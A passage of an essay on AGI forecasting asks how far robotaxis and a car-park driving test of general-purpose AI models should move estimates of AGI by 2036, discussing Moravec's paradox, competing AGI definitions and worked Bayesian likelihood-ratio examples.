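Still, Bouchard's question has a different answer now. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a driverless car since 14 October. If the lack of robotaxis in 2023 was evidence against AGI arriving soon, their spread since then must count as evidence for it. Anyone persuaded by the argument in 2023 should now be more confident in early AGI, but only a little, because Level 5 still doesn't exist and engineers built these cars for one task.

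### Moravec's observation and the robots of 2026

Bouchard assumed that machines should master driving early because it seems to need little intelligence. Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

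Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been evolving the ability to sense and move for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing and walking easy because evolution has made them extremely good at both. Mathematics feels hard because our species is new to it, and it may not be especially hard in itself.

Much of what has happened in 2026 fits this pattern. AI has proved famous conjectures, yet three of the four models in the car park failed to get halfway around the cones. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that nearly all visible progress in AI has been in work done inside a computer. A reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked two leading roboticists whether their companies' best-known robots could handle any stairs or doorway.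 One answered, "Not reliably," and the other didn't think the problem was completely solved.

Even successes in robotics can be modest. The French company Gobano Robotics says its robot folded towels for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate. But the robot was designed for the job, and *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that it worked at only 68 percent of a person's pace.

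*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers find neither kind very interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ, and among those the paradox is bound to look true. The paradox has also failed as a prediction. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, until deep learning brought rapid progress around 2012.

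These are good reasons not to treat the paradox as a law, but they don't support Bouchard's assumption either. If there is no reliable relationship between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines, the fact that most adults can drive is no reason to expect machines to learn to drive early.

The supply of training data explains the pattern better than evolution does. As Newman notes, language models could learn from existing books and web pages. Robots have nothing comparable, and recordings of people at work leave out most of the information about force, such as how hard someone pushes a door. According to Quanta Magazine, this is partly why the humanoid robot Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it picks up car parts.

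Driving is unusual among physical tasks in two ways. Companies can record what a driver sees and does over millions of miles, and a car is supposed to avoid touching anything except the road. These differences help explain why driverless taxis arrived before useful household robots. They also make success at driving only weak evidence of whether AI could soon repair a boiler or look after a toddler.

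### What driving shows under each definition of AGI

| What AGI has to do | Who uses this definition | What driving shows |
|---|---|---|
| All non-physical work | The LEAP panel, and Kokotajlo in 2023 | Little, since an AGI might not be able to drive |
| Every task or occupation | The AI Impacts survey | Machines that can't drive as well as people rule AGI out |
| Learn new skills efficiently | François Chollet | The amount of practice matters most |
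| Adapt quickly to any useful task | Goldfeder and colleagues | The speed of learning matters most |

If AGI is defined by cognitive work, the ability to drive is some evidence of how close it is, though weak. Ramabadran and colleagues point out that the abilities the models lacked in the car park, such as acting under time pressure and following through on an accurate diagnosis, matter well beyond driving. For example, an AI accountant that correctly explained its mistake and then repeated it would be unreliable too.

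If AGI must be able to do every job, Brooks is right that it can't arrive before machines can drive. But the "full automation of labor" question in the AI Impacts survey allows a different machine for each occupation, so Waymo's cars are direct evidence of progress towards that milestone, whether or not a chatbot can drive.

Definitions based on learning reverse this. A general-purpose model that became a competent driver in 20 hours would be more impressive than a driverless taxi trained on a vast amount of data, even if the model drove much worse.

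Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to outdo people at anything they can do and learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect such a system to combine specialised parts, so an AI that trained a separate network to drive could presumably count as one.

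But the proposal doesn't specify how to measure speed. KE:SAI's driving policy learned in less than a day, while a teenager usually takes months, yet it used about 25 times as many hours of driving as a British learner. The policy would do badly under Chollet's definition, which counts experience, while a measure based on elapsed time would favour it. So the proposal is of little use for judging driving until someone decides which kind of speed matters. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks count as useful, though driving surely would.

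### How far should evidence about driving move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is coming by 2036 ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

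Suppose someone gave AGI within ten years a 30 percent chance before the car park experiment, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose they also thought a general-purpose model had a 60 percent chance of finishing the course if AGI was coming by 2036 and a 50 percent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so if the model finishes, their odds rise to 0.51, which is a probability of 34 percent.

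The table compares this with a much harder test, in which a general-purpose model learns to drive on ordinary roads, with a supervisor, after 20 hours of practice. All the chances are illustrative, and both rows start from 30 percent.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI is coming by 2036 | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast after success | New forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
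| A model finishes the cone course in 2026 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% | 26% |
| A model learns to drive on roads in 20 hours by the end of 2027 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% | 24% |

Finishing the cone course would be only weak evidence that AGI is close, because the car park was empty, the car moved very slowly, and people had adapted the controls to suit the models. Learning to drive on roads in 20 hours would show that a model can quickly apply its general knowledge to a demanding physical skill, which Yann LeCun says today's AI cannot do.

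Failure at the harder test changes the forecast much less than success does, because a model would probably not learn this quickly by 2027 even if AGI is coming by 2036.

The two camps would mostly disagree about the table's 50 percent figure for the cone course. An enthusiast might say that if today's methods were a dead end, a model without driving training would have had only a 20 percent chance of finishing. That gives a ratio of 3 and raises the forecast to 56 percent. A sceptic might say that any model with decent vision could eventually get around some cones, and put the chance at 60 percent whether or not today's methods are a dead end. The forecast would then stay at 30 percent.

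Neither position fits the results perfectly. The course can't have been trivial, since three of the four models failed. But in the same experiment, Astra finished the course and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not, which suggests that ordinary improvements from one model to the next were enough. Ramabadran and colleagues say only that the models had "likely" received no driving-specific training. If Astra had some, its success is less surprising under either position, and the ratio is probably closer to 1.

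On the 20-hour test, the camps would partly swap positions. A sceptic who thinks fast learning is the main thing AI lacks might put the chance of success without AGI by 2036 at 1 percent instead of 5. Success would then be 30 times as likely with AGI as without it, so seeing it would raise a 30 percent forecast of AGI to 93 percent, and even a 5 percent forecast to 61 percent.

An enthusiast who defines AGI as AI that can do a remote worker's job might raise their forecast less after a driving success, because such an AGI wouldn't need to drive. If they give success a 10 percent chance with AGI by 2036 and a 5 percent chance without it, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and success raises their forecast of AGI by 2036 from 30 to 46 percent.

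The 24 percent in the table applies only if a developer makes a serious attempt. If nobody tries by the end of 2027, the lack of a success should barely change anyone's forecast.
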